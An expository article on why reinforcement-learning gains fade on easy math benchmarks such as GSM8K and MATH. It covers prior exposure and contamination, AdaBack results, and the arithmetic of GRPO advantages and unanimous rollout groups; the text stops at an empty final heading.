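# Why reinforcement learning gains vanish on easy math benchmarks: reward saturation and prior exposure to the problems

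## Background: training by checked answers, and the math datasets used for it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Mathematics suits the method because a final answer is usually a single number or expression, and much of the published work uses the same few public collections of math problems. These collections are now easy for many models. When a model can already solve most of its training problems, the training score soon reaches its maximum, and then longer training or a better method shows little gain. Researchers usually explain this by saying either that the problems are too easy for the model or that the model already trained on them at an earlier stage.

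### How a language model is made

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The Chinese company Alibaba pretrained its Qwen family of open models on up to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

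Some developers add a math-heavy stage in the middle of training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained the base version of GPT-4 further on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of math problems, solutions and discussion. Such a stage can substantially improve a model's math scores. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek trained a small model on 150 billion tokens of math, and its score on grade-school problems rose from 2.9% to 20.5%.

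Everything after this is called post-training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. The usual form is instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an instruct model that answers requests in an expected format. In preference tuning, a model trained on human preferences scores the answers, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program scores them.

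Reinforcement learning generally comes late in training, when the model can already do a lot, though some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter math model correctly answered 82.9% of the test problems in GSM8K, the grade-school math dataset, before reinforcement learning and 88.2% afterwards.

### One training step

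*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a short problem from the GSM8K training split: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? The answer is 72.

Each training step starts with a random batch of these problems. For each problem, the current model generates a group of rollouts, which are complete answers including the reasoning. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ. Suppose it generates eight rollouts for one problem. Six add 48 and 24 to get 72, one doubles instead of halving and gets 144, and one stops at 24.

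Next the program finds the final answer in each rollout and compares it with the reference. Under the rule that Wu and colleagues describe, the reward, called a verifiable reward, is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 72 through two errors that cancel out still earns a 1. Prompts commonly tell the model to put its final answer in a box, because a correct answer earns a 0 if it is written where the program does not search.

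The group's average reward is 0.75, so six rollouts scored above average and two below. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average, suitably scaled. The update makes the tokens in the six above-average rollouts more probable and those in the other two less probable, and the next step starts from the slightly changed model.

This procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the group's average score as the estimate. It also uses clipping to limit what the model can gain from a large change in any token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy. DeepSeek drew 64 rollouts per question and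 scored them with a learned reward model. Later work on verifiable rewards kept the procedure but replaced the reward model with a checking program.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Training problems | Test problems | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 7,500 | about 1,000 | Word problems by hired writers |
| MATH | 7,500 | 5,000 | US high-school competitions |
| MATH-500 | MATH's training split, or 12,000 problems in the original study | 500 | Random sample of MATH's test set |
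| AIME | No official split | 30 a year through 2026 | One US invitational exam |

GSM8K is the easiest of the four. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Its problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the one about Natalia's clips is among the simpler ones. The researchers judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

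Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected harder problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colors. When the team gave 20 test problems to university students, one who disliked mathematics solved 8 and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

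Both teams thought their datasets were hard. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried scored 6.9%, and they extrapolated that reaching 40% would take about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, which is impractical. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that reaching 80% on their own dataset would take 10<sup>16</sup> parameters. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exceeded both scores within three years, so whether a dataset is easy depends on the model.

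MATH-500 is a by-product of Lightman and colleagues' need for more training problems. They moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. The sample resembles the full test set in subject and difficulty. Other researchers adopted it as a shorter version of the MATH test.

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) offers the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) to students who did very well in an earlier round. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily grade them. The first problem of the 2025 AIME I, which appears with solutions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, is to find the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b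 + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, and the answer is 70.

Since AIME has no official split between training and test problems, researchers make their own, usually by year. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a paper on models that grade individual reasoning steps, used the problems from 1983 to 2023 for training and the 2024 problems for testing. A year's test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

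### Training reward, test accuracy and pass@k

Results on these datasets use three different measures, which can give quite different values. For example, if a training batch has four problems with eight rollouts each, and 31 of the 32 rollouts are correct, the training reward is 31/32, or 0.97.

Suppose a test has two problems that were not in the training set. The model's solve rate, the probability that one rollout is correct, is 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, so its expected accuracy with one attempt at each is 0.50. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For independent rollouts and a solve rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Pass@8 is therefore almost exactly 1 on the first problem and 0.57 on the second, and it averages 0.78 over the test.

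One model has a training reward of 0.97 on the problems it practices on, a test accuracy of 0.50 on new problems, and a pass@8 of 0.78, which is the share of problems it solves at least once in eight tries. Because several tries show what a model can reach, Wu and colleagues treat a model's pass@16 before reinforcement learning as a plausible ceiling on its accuracy.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model for 100 passes through the GSM8K solutions. Its accuracy with a single guess kept improving almost throughout, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses no longer covered many different solutions. That was supervised training, but in reinforcement learning too, a rise in single-guess accuracy alone does not show that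 a model can solve more problems than before.

### Permitted exposure and contamination

"The model has seen the data" can mean at least three things, with different consequences. Exposure is the general term for any earlier training on the problems or on close variants of them.

Models may be trained on a dataset's published training split, which was released for that purpose. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, all taken from its instruction-tuning data, so the model had already trained on them before the first rollout. This can raise the training reward from the start, but it doesn't invalidate the test score, because the test problems are different.

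Training on similar problems is also legitimate, and it is largely how a model learns mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues released a practice corpus alongside MATH, with over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and about 5 million computer-generated ones. But it is hard to say how similar is too similar, since a test problem with its names and numbers changed is also a similar problem. Cobbe and colleagues tried to keep GSM8K free of problems written from a common template, so that its test problems would not be near-copies of its training problems.

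Contamination is exposure to the test items themselves, and it makes the test score an unreliable measure of ability on new problems. Whether a model is contaminated depends on both its training data and the test. A model trained on the 12,000 problems of Lightman and colleagues is clean with respect to MATH-500 but badly contaminated with respect to the full MATH test. Contamination can also be unintentional. Lightman and colleagues thought some MATH test problems were probably in their pretraining data, because people discuss them online. They filtered MathMix by matching strings of text, but this kind of filter misses reworded problems. Testing on problems published after the training data ends gives firmer protection. MAA's *AMC Registration + Information* page lists the 2026 AIME exams for February 5 and 11, so a model whose training data ended before then cannot have trained on the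 published problems, though it may well have trained on very similar ones.

Lightman and colleagues argued that leaked test problems would raise the scores of all their methods about equally, so comparisons between the methods would still be valid. That is reasonable for their study, which compared ways of choosing among answers from one fixed model, but it is less safe for reinforcement learning, which changes the model that produces the answers. Wu and colleagues contend that leaked test problems explain why some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when the reward is random.

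A leaked test set cannot by itself explain a high training reward, since the reward comes from the training problems. Explaining fast saturation by prior exposure requires showing that the model had already seen those training problems.

### The puzzle

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem while testing a new training method, AdaBack, in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. AdaBack shows the model the first part of a reference solution, lets it write the rest, and shortens the revealed part as the model succeeds. It is meant for problems that the model would almost never solve unaided.

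On the GSM8K test, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama family scored 36.7% after supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and 43.2% when AdaBack replaced the ordinary method. With 3 billion parameters, the model scored 72.7% with the ordinary method and 70.7% with AdaBack. The team also saw no benefit from AdaBack for an instruct version of Llama on MATH or for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. They link the three cases without a benefit to reward saturation, in which ordinary reinforcement learning reaches a perfect training reward early in the run.

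Amani and colleagues give both of the usual explanations. They write that the dataset is too simple for the model, and that this suggests the model probably encountered much of it during pretraining. The second claim does not follow from the first, because "easy" describes only the model's current solve rate, which could be high because of exposure to the problems or because of broad practice on other mathematics. On newly written problems of the same difficulty, a model with a general command of grade-school arithmetic should do about as well as on GSM8K, while a model that depends on earlier training on the GSM8K problems should do worse.

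## What early reward saturation looks like in reported training runs

Amani and colleagues describe their runs in enough detail to check part of their reasoning. The check depends on how AdaBack chooses its hints, because the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that a model can already solve.

### How AdaBack sets the size of a hint

AdaBack keeps a separate range of hint sizes for every training problem. The range starts at 0 to 1, where 0 reveals nothing and 1 reveals the whole reference solution. Each time the problem comes up, the method draws a hint size at random from the range, and the model writes eight rollouts that continue from the revealed part. If their average reward is below 0.5, the drawn size becomes the lower limit. Otherwise, the drawn size becomes the upper limit and the lower limit resets to 0.

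For example, suppose a solution has 40 tokens and AdaBack first draws a hint fraction of 0.6. The model receives the first 24 tokens and gets six of its eight rollouts right, so the range for future draws becomes 0 to 0.6. If the next draw is 0.2, the model receives only 8 tokens. Suppose it gets two rollouts right. The range then narrows to 0.2 to 0.6. If the model later succeeds with a hint of 0.3, the range becomes 0 to 0.3, which allows smaller hints again. One time in ten, AdaBack ignores the range and gives no hint, because the model won't have hints in the final test.

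Amani and colleagues justify this with an idealized example. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For ten steps and p = 0.5, about one rollout in a thousand is correct, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never has one to reinforce. Revealing nine of the steps raises the chance to one in two.

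The team built an artificial task of this kind, a chain of 16 steps in which each step depends on the one before and a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. They first fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then stayed at a reward of 0.1, the reward for a well-formed wrong answer. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations.

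On an easy problem, the same rule quickly removes the hint. Each success halves the hint on average, so by the fifth draw in a run of successes the model receives only about 3% of the solution. From then on AdaBack is almost identical to the ordinary method, so there is no reason to expect it to do better. If AdaBack brings no gain, that is evidence that the solve rate was already high, but it doesn't show why.

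### The runs without a gain

The table gives the final test accuracy, in percent, of the Llama base models. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 7.9 | 63.7 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 36.7 | 72.7 | 7.4 | 17.7 |
| AdaBack | 39.2 | 73.3 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
| SFT, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 70.7 | 9.5 | 19.9 |

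Amani and colleagues count the 3B model on GSM8K among their failure cases, but AdaBack did slightly worse than the ordinary method only after supervised fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it raised the score from 63.7% to 73.3%. The pretrained model and dataset were the same in both cases, so pretraining must have left room for improvement on GSM8K. More likely, fine-tuning on worked solutions and practicing on partly revealed ones teach the model much the same thing, so it gains little from the second after the first.

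The three scores between 70.7% and 73.3% are also close enough that the differences between them could be mostly noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 73% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. R3, an older hint method, reached 74.2% where AdaBack reached 73.3%, a difference that Amani and colleagues call small relative to the variance of this kind of training.

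The team gives two timescales for saturation in the other failure cases, Llama 3B-Instruct on MATH and Qwen2.5-1.5B (base and instruct) on GSM8K. Llama solved nearly all the MATH questions within "a few hundred iterations". The team's general explanation is that ordinary training reaches a perfect training reward within "a few iterations", and they describe the Qwen models' test reward in the same terms.

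The team used a batch size of 256 with eight rollouts per problem. Each iteration covered 32 problems if the 256 are rollouts, or 256 if they are problems, so five iterations covered either 160 or 1,280 of the roughly 7,500 training problems. If the Qwen models' test score stopped rising by that point, the rise can't have come from memorizing individual problems during the run, since the models had practiced on at most about a sixth of the training problems and none of the test problems. In that case, either the models already had the ability or they learned something general very fast, such as where to write the answer.

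Three hundred iterations amount to between 1.3 and 10 passes through MATH's training split, which gives the model plenty of time to learn particular problems.

The word "saturate" is ambiguous here too. When training reward saturates near 1, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the training problems. A test curve is also said to saturate when it goes flat, but this can happen at any score, so it does not mean that the model has solved the test.

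### From fast saturation to pretraining

Amani and colleagues word their inference about prior exposure in three ways. In the main text, they write that the models have likely encountered much of the dataset during pretraining. In the caption to the MATH curves, they say Llama may have had heavy exposure to similar examples. In the conclusion, they write that the base model has "already memorized much of the task". These are separate claims, because a model can practice on thousands of similar problems without memorizing any of them, and it can see a problem once in pretraining and retain nothing useful.

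None of the saturated runs includes a comparison with unseen problems of equal difficulty, which the inference requires. The team built altered versions of GSM8K but reports scores on them only for the two Llama base models, not for the instruct and Qwen models.

The Llama family allows an indirect test of whether exposure to MATH in pretraining is enough to make it easy. Meta made the instruct models by putting the pretrained ones through several further rounds of training, according to its model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B size. Each round combined supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training) and preference optimization. The 3B base and instruct models therefore share the same pretraining, so if exposure were enough, MATH should be easy for both.

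The base model scored between 15.0% and 19.9% on the MATH test, even after thousands of iterations of reinforcement learning. The instruct model scored 48.0% before Amani and colleagues trained it, according to Meta's evaluation results, which NVIDIA's *Model Information* reproduces. The two sets of results use different prompts and scoring, so the exact gap means little, but 28 points is a lot to attribute to prompting. Most of the difference must come from what Meta did after pretraining.

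Pretraining exposure may still have contributed. The base model might have retained something from MATH problems that it could not use until later training taught it to write out long solutions. Also, if the model had seen only the training problems, these test scores would not show it. But pretraining exposure is at most part of the explanation. Meta's later training could have included the MATH training split, or it could have improved the model's mathematics in general. The model card does not list the problems Meta used, so it cannot show which of these happened.

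The instruct model's score of 48.0% means it fails about half the test problems, so it is also hard to call MATH too simple for it. When Amani and colleagues write that the model solved nearly all questions within a few hundred iterations, they almost certainly mean the training questions. Taking a 3-billion-parameter model from 48% to nearly 100% on the MATH test with ordinary reinforcement learning would have been a much bigger result than AdaBack.

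So the model either learned most of the training questions during the run or started with a solve rate on them far above its 48% on the test questions. A high starting solve rate would be good evidence that Meta had already trained it on those questions. Measuring the model's accuracy on both splits with the same prompt before the first update would distinguish the two cases.

### A full training reward and a test score of 73%

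Amani and colleagues also list the 3B model's GSM8K run among those that reach a perfect training reward. But after supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, the model failed 27% of the test problems. If GSM8K were just too easy for the model, it should have done nearly as well on the test problems as on the training problems, since the two sets are of the same kind, so something must have made the training problems easier for it.

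The scoring rule explains very little of this. The team's setup gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, which could raise the average reward of a model with 73% accuracy to about 0.76, well below 1.

Supervised fine-tuning is a much better candidate. The 72.7% model first imitated the reference solutions to the GSM8K training problems and then practiced on the same problems by reinforcement learning. Amani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, in an extreme case, the model may memorize the answers during fine-tuning and have no reason to explore afterwards. We know this exposure occurred because it was part of the team's training procedure, and it is unrelated to pretraining.

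The reinforcement learning run could have had the same effect. The team usually trained for at least 10,000 iterations, or about 43 to 340 passes through the GSM8K training split. After that much repetition, a model can overfit, giving the right answers to familiar problems without getting better at word problems. The timing of the reward increase should distinguish the two causes. If the model memorized the answers during fine-tuning, the reward is near 1 from the first iteration. If it overfitted during reinforcement learning, the reward climbs over several passes while the test score stays flat. The remark about "a few iterations" suggests that the model memorized the answers during fine-tuning, if the remark applies to this run as well as the Qwen ones.

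During AdaBack training, the model earns part of its reward with the help of hints, so the reward can be high while the model's solve rate without hints is still modest.

### Two runs with Qwen3-4B

In Verma's GSM8K run, the test score came close to the maximum. Verma trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem, and scored it on all 1,319 test problems.

| Training step | Test accuracy |
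|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% |
| 50 | 93.0% |
| 100 | 94.62% |
| 150 | 94.62% |
| 200 | 94.54% |
| 250 | 94.85% |

Nearly all of the gain came in the first 50 steps. Between steps 100 and 250, the number of correct answers rose only from 1,248 to 1,251. Verma concludes that the run should have stopped earlier, and interprets the plateau as the point where training has reinforced nearly all the success the model could already produce. A natural explanation is that the problems are easy for the model, since it does well on problems it did not practice on during the run. However, leaked test problems would produce the same curve, and some of the early rise may come from the model learning the answer format.

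Verma warns against confusing saturation with collapse, a different plateau that looks the same on a reward chart. When all the rollouts for a problem receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In collapse, most groups have uniform rewards even though the model could still improve, whereas in saturation, rewards still vary within groups but their average is close to its ceiling. In an extreme case of collapse, a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition problems got every rollout wrong on about 70% of its steps, for a reward of 0. Verma was ready to end the run before noticing that the remaining steps had a healthy average reward of 0.48.

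The resulting advice is to record the share of unanimous groups, stop if the groups still vary near a ceiling, and change the reward if most are unanimous. This works for hard problems but can mislead on easy ones. If every problem has a solve rate of 0.95, about 66% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and the share is higher if solve rates vary around that average. A run that had finished learning would then count as collapsed. Recording all-correct and all-wrong groups separately avoids this mistake, and Verma recommends that split, though for choosing training data.

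*Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a run with the same model and dataset as Verma's. The reward at the first step was about 0.71, while Verma's run started at 81.7% accuracy. The paper attributes the lower start to the strict answer format required of rollouts in training, because of which the model loses points it would get in a standard evaluation. A starting reward can therefore understate how much of a dataset a model can already solve.

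This run also shows that a better method can still make a difference on GSM8K. The researchers compared ordinary training with their method, SRRL, on 473 held-out problems over 219 steps. The two curves were hard to tell apart until about step 50, and after that SRRL stayed ahead. Verma saw ordinary training level off by step 100 on the same model and dataset. AdaBack's failures are therefore partly specific to AdaBack, because hints help only where unaided rollouts rarely succeed. Another kind of method may still help on easier problems.

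Progress slowed after about 65 steps, and the paper links this to a limit set by the model's math-heavy pretraining. As with AdaBack, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for a claim about pretraining, because any run slows down as the model runs out of problems it sometimes gets wrong.

### The explanations that remain possible

Four explanations are compatible with at least some of these runs, and several can be true of the same run.

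| Explanation | Reward at the first step | Test accuracy during training | Runs that it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: the model has the general skill that the problems require | High, and about as high on new problems | High from the start, with little further gain | Qwen3-4B on GSM8K; Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K |
| Exposure: the model trained on the problems or close variants earlier | High, and higher than on new problems of equal difficulty | Misleadingly high only if test problems leaked too | Llama 3B on GSM8K after fine-tuning, where the exposure is certain; possibly all the others |
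| Answer format: the model solves problems but writes the answer where the program does not find it | Low | Jumps within a few steps, together with the training reward | Both Qwen models on GSM8K |
| Overfitting: the model learns the answers to particular problems during the run | Well below 1 | Levels off while the training reward continues toward 1 | Llama 3B-Instruct on MATH; Llama 3B on GSM8K |

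A training log can provide much of the evidence for format learning, which appears as a sudden rise in readable answers in the first steps, and for overfitting, which appears as a widening gap between training reward and test accuracy. Easy problems and prior exposure can produce identical logs, with a high reward from the first step and little change afterwards, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the run.

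## Why a solved problem stops teaching the model

Easy problems and prior exposure can produce identical training logs because the GRPO update depends only on which rollouts are correct, not on why the model gets them right. With rewards of 0 and 1, a little algebra gives the strength of the update at any solve rate.

### The advantage in a unanimous group

For a group of G rollouts, GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i from its reward r<sub>i</sub>:

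A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of the G rollouts are correct, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

In the example of Natalia's clips, six of the eight rollouts were correct, so μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or 0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75/0.433, or −1.73.

Now suppose all eight rollouts are correct. The average reward is 1, so the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, but programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly 0. The same happens when all eight are wrong, because the numerator is then 0 − 0. GRPO multiplies each rollout's contribution to the update by its advantage, so a group with identical rewards contributes nothing, even though generating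 and checking its rollouts takes as much computation as for any other group.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, only GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy remains, because it does not depend on the rewards. The update then pulls the model back toward the reference. In the paper's training runs, which taught models to operate phone apps, the share of rollouts with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. Many math runs now leave the penalty out, so a group with identical rewards has no effect on the model.

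### How often a group is unanimous

If the rollouts are independent and each is correct with probability p, all G are correct with probability p<sup>G</sup> and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. The two cases exclude each other, so the chance of a unanimous group is

p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>

| Solve rate p | Unanimous groups, G = 8 | Unanimous groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
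| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a solve rate of 0.05 also gives a unanimous group 66% of the time, but in nearly all of those groups every answer is wrong.

The table applies to a single problem. For a whole dataset, the formula has to be averaged over the problems, because applying it to the average solve rate can be very misleading. If every problem has a solve rate of 0.75, 10% of groups of eight are unanimous. If half the problems have a solve rate of 1 and the other half 0.5, the average is still 0.75, but just over 50% of groups are unanimous. Real collections are closer to the second case. Bay and Yearick (2026) report in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups were unanimous for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on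 one large public collection.

Larger groups are less likely to contain only correct or only incorrect answers, but this benefit shrinks as the solve rate approaches 1. At a solve rate of exactly 1, every answer is correct regardless of group size.

### One failure among eight rollouts

Suppose seven rollouts are correct and one is wrong. Then μ = 0.875 and σ = 0.331, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The failure counts seven times as much as each success, but this only partly makes up for how rare failures are, so the update still weakens as the problem gets closer to being solved.

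Bay and Yearick show this with an exact formula for one group. Each rollout has a direction in which moving the parameters makes that rollout more probable. The group's update equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and the average direction of the wrong ones. In the example, the seven successes have a combined weight of 7 × 0.38/8, or 0.33. The single failure has the same weight, 2.65/8, because its negative advantage is as large as the seven positive ones combined.

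An evenly split group has σ = 0.5, so a group with one failure gives an update about two-thirds as strong. That is still substantial, but such groups become rare as the solve rate rises. About 28% of groups of eight contain exactly one failure at a solve rate of 0.95, compared with only about 7% at 0.99.

For large groups, the average strength has a simple form, which Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, derive from the two possible advantages. A wrong rollout has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1: about −4.4 at a solve rate of 0.95 and −10 at 0.99. But a wrong rollout occurs only a fraction 1 − p of the time. Multiplying the size of the advantage by the frequency gives

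(1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

For correct and failed rollouts alike, the share of rollouts multiplied by the size of their advantage is 0.5 at a solve rate of 0.5, 0.22 at 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.99. Failures become rare faster than their advantages grow, so the expected update shrinks toward zero.

In practice the decline is steeper, because groups are small. With eight rollouts, the advantage cannot fall below −2.65, so a rare failure gets less weight than the large-group formula assumes. Bay and Yearick's calculation implies that a group of eight achieves 93% of the large-group value at a solve rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.95. Reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 11 rollouts at the lower solve rate and 69 at the higher.

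These formulas give the strength of the update only up to a factor that varies from problem to problem, because the distance the parameters move also depends on how much the correct and wrong rollouts differ. The formulas also leave out clipping and assume that the current model generated the rollouts. None of this changes the result that the update is zero when the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong.

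### Removing the division

The division by σ is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), that uses r<sub>i</sub> − μ alone. In the group with one failure, the advantages become +0.125 and −0.875. Unanimous groups still give zero, because every r<sub>i</sub> equals μ. In mixed groups, the strength of the update becomes σ<sup>2</sup> instead of σ, and its average falls in proportion to p(1 − p).

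The table compares the expected strength at each solve rate with the strength at 0.5, calculated from Bay and Yearick's formulas.

| Solve rate p | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, G = 8 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 82% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 25% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 6% | 4% |

Removing the division by σ further weakens the update from nearly solved problems, but with eight rollouts the difference is small. When the solve rate is near 1, almost every mixed group has exactly one failure and therefore the same σ, so dividing by σ acts much like raising the learning rate.

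Liu and colleagues criticize GRPO's division by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, because it gives questions that are too easy or too hard a higher weight than they would have without the division. In a large group, dividing by σ multiplies the update by 4.6 at a solve rate of 0.95 and by only 2 at 0.5. This makes the update at 0.95 larger relative to the update at 0.5, but it is still the smaller of the two.

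According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the simplest form of policy-gradient training increases the average solve rate, while GRPO approximately increases the average of arcsin(√p), where p is the solve rate on each problem. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 counts the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 under the first objective, but about three times as much under GRPO's. GRPO therefore gives more weight to the last few percentage points, but a small group of sampled answers rarely contains the failures needed to make those gains.

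### A learned baseline meets the same limit

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a rollout's advantage is, in the simplest case, its reward minus a second network's prediction of that reward. If the network predicts 0.85 and all eight rollouts receive a reward of 1 for correct answers, each has an advantage of +0.15, and the parameters still change.

This movement makes whichever solutions the model happened to generate more probable, but over many draws these changes cancel out on average. So subtracting the same number from every reward for a problem leaves the expected update unchanged. With a perfect prediction of 0.95, a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.05 and a wrong one −0.95. Weighted by their frequencies, both have magnitude 0.0475, which is p(1 − p), as in Dr. GRPO.

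Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that for any prompt and any bounded reward, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The constant depends on the length of the answer and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. As the solve rate approaches 1, the standard deviation approaches 0, so the gradient must too. They proved the same bound for PPO at the start of each round of updates, when the model is still the version that generated the rollouts.

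Adam, the usual optimizer, only partly corrects for the weak gradients from saturated problems. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a batch of weak gradients can still produce a step of normal size, but the proportions within the batch stay the same. A saturated problem still contributes far less than a problem the model solves half the time. If nearly every problem in the batch is saturated, the few failures determine the direction of the step, which makes it noisy.

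Razin and colleagues were mainly worried about prompts on which all of a model's answers are about equally bad. They found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. On these prompts, a vanishing gradient leaves the model stuck at a low reward. A saturated problem is a milder case. At a solve rate of 0.99, the model can gain at most 0.01 on the problem itself, so a small gradient is reasonable. But training still wastes compute on rollouts that change nothing, and it misses any improvement elsewhere that more practice on the problem could have brought.

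### The advantage collapse rate

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced a statistic for monitoring the share of unanimous groups during training. This advantage collapse rate is the fraction of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below 0.000001. It takes almost no extra computation, since GRPO already calculates the standard deviation.

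The team trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem. The average rate under ordinary GRPO was between 28% and 45%. They describe this rate as the share of training batches affected, but their formula measures the share of groups.

Those rates are surprisingly high. The team had chosen problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time, and at those solve rates at most 6% of groups should be unanimous. Yet when they trained that same model, 40% of groups were unanimous. The solve rates during training must have been much closer to 0% or 100% than the selection suggested, either because the original estimates were rough or because the model changed as it trained. Choosing problems by difficulty once, before training starts, therefore does not guarantee mixed groups.

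He and colleagues then tested whether the rate predicts a run's final accuracy. They trained 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500, accounting for 62% of the variance (R² = 0.617). In the linear fit, a 10-percentage-point increase in the rate corresponds to a final accuracy about 3 points lower.

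This correlation is useful for spotting bad runs early, but it doesn't show that unanimous groups cause the lower accuracy. Some of it must reflect model size, because small models fail more often, which gives them more all-wrong groups, and they would also score lower on MATH-500 without any training. In the team's comparison of model sizes, the 0.5B and 1.5B models had unanimous-group rates above 70% and accuracies below 35%, while the models from 3B up had rates below 40% and accuracies above 50%.

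An experiment with sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, gives another reason not to treat the rate as a target. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rate from 46% to 8%, but accuracy was highest at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. More randomness produces more mixed groups partly by making the model fail at problems it could otherwise solve.

### Telling solved problems from impossible ones

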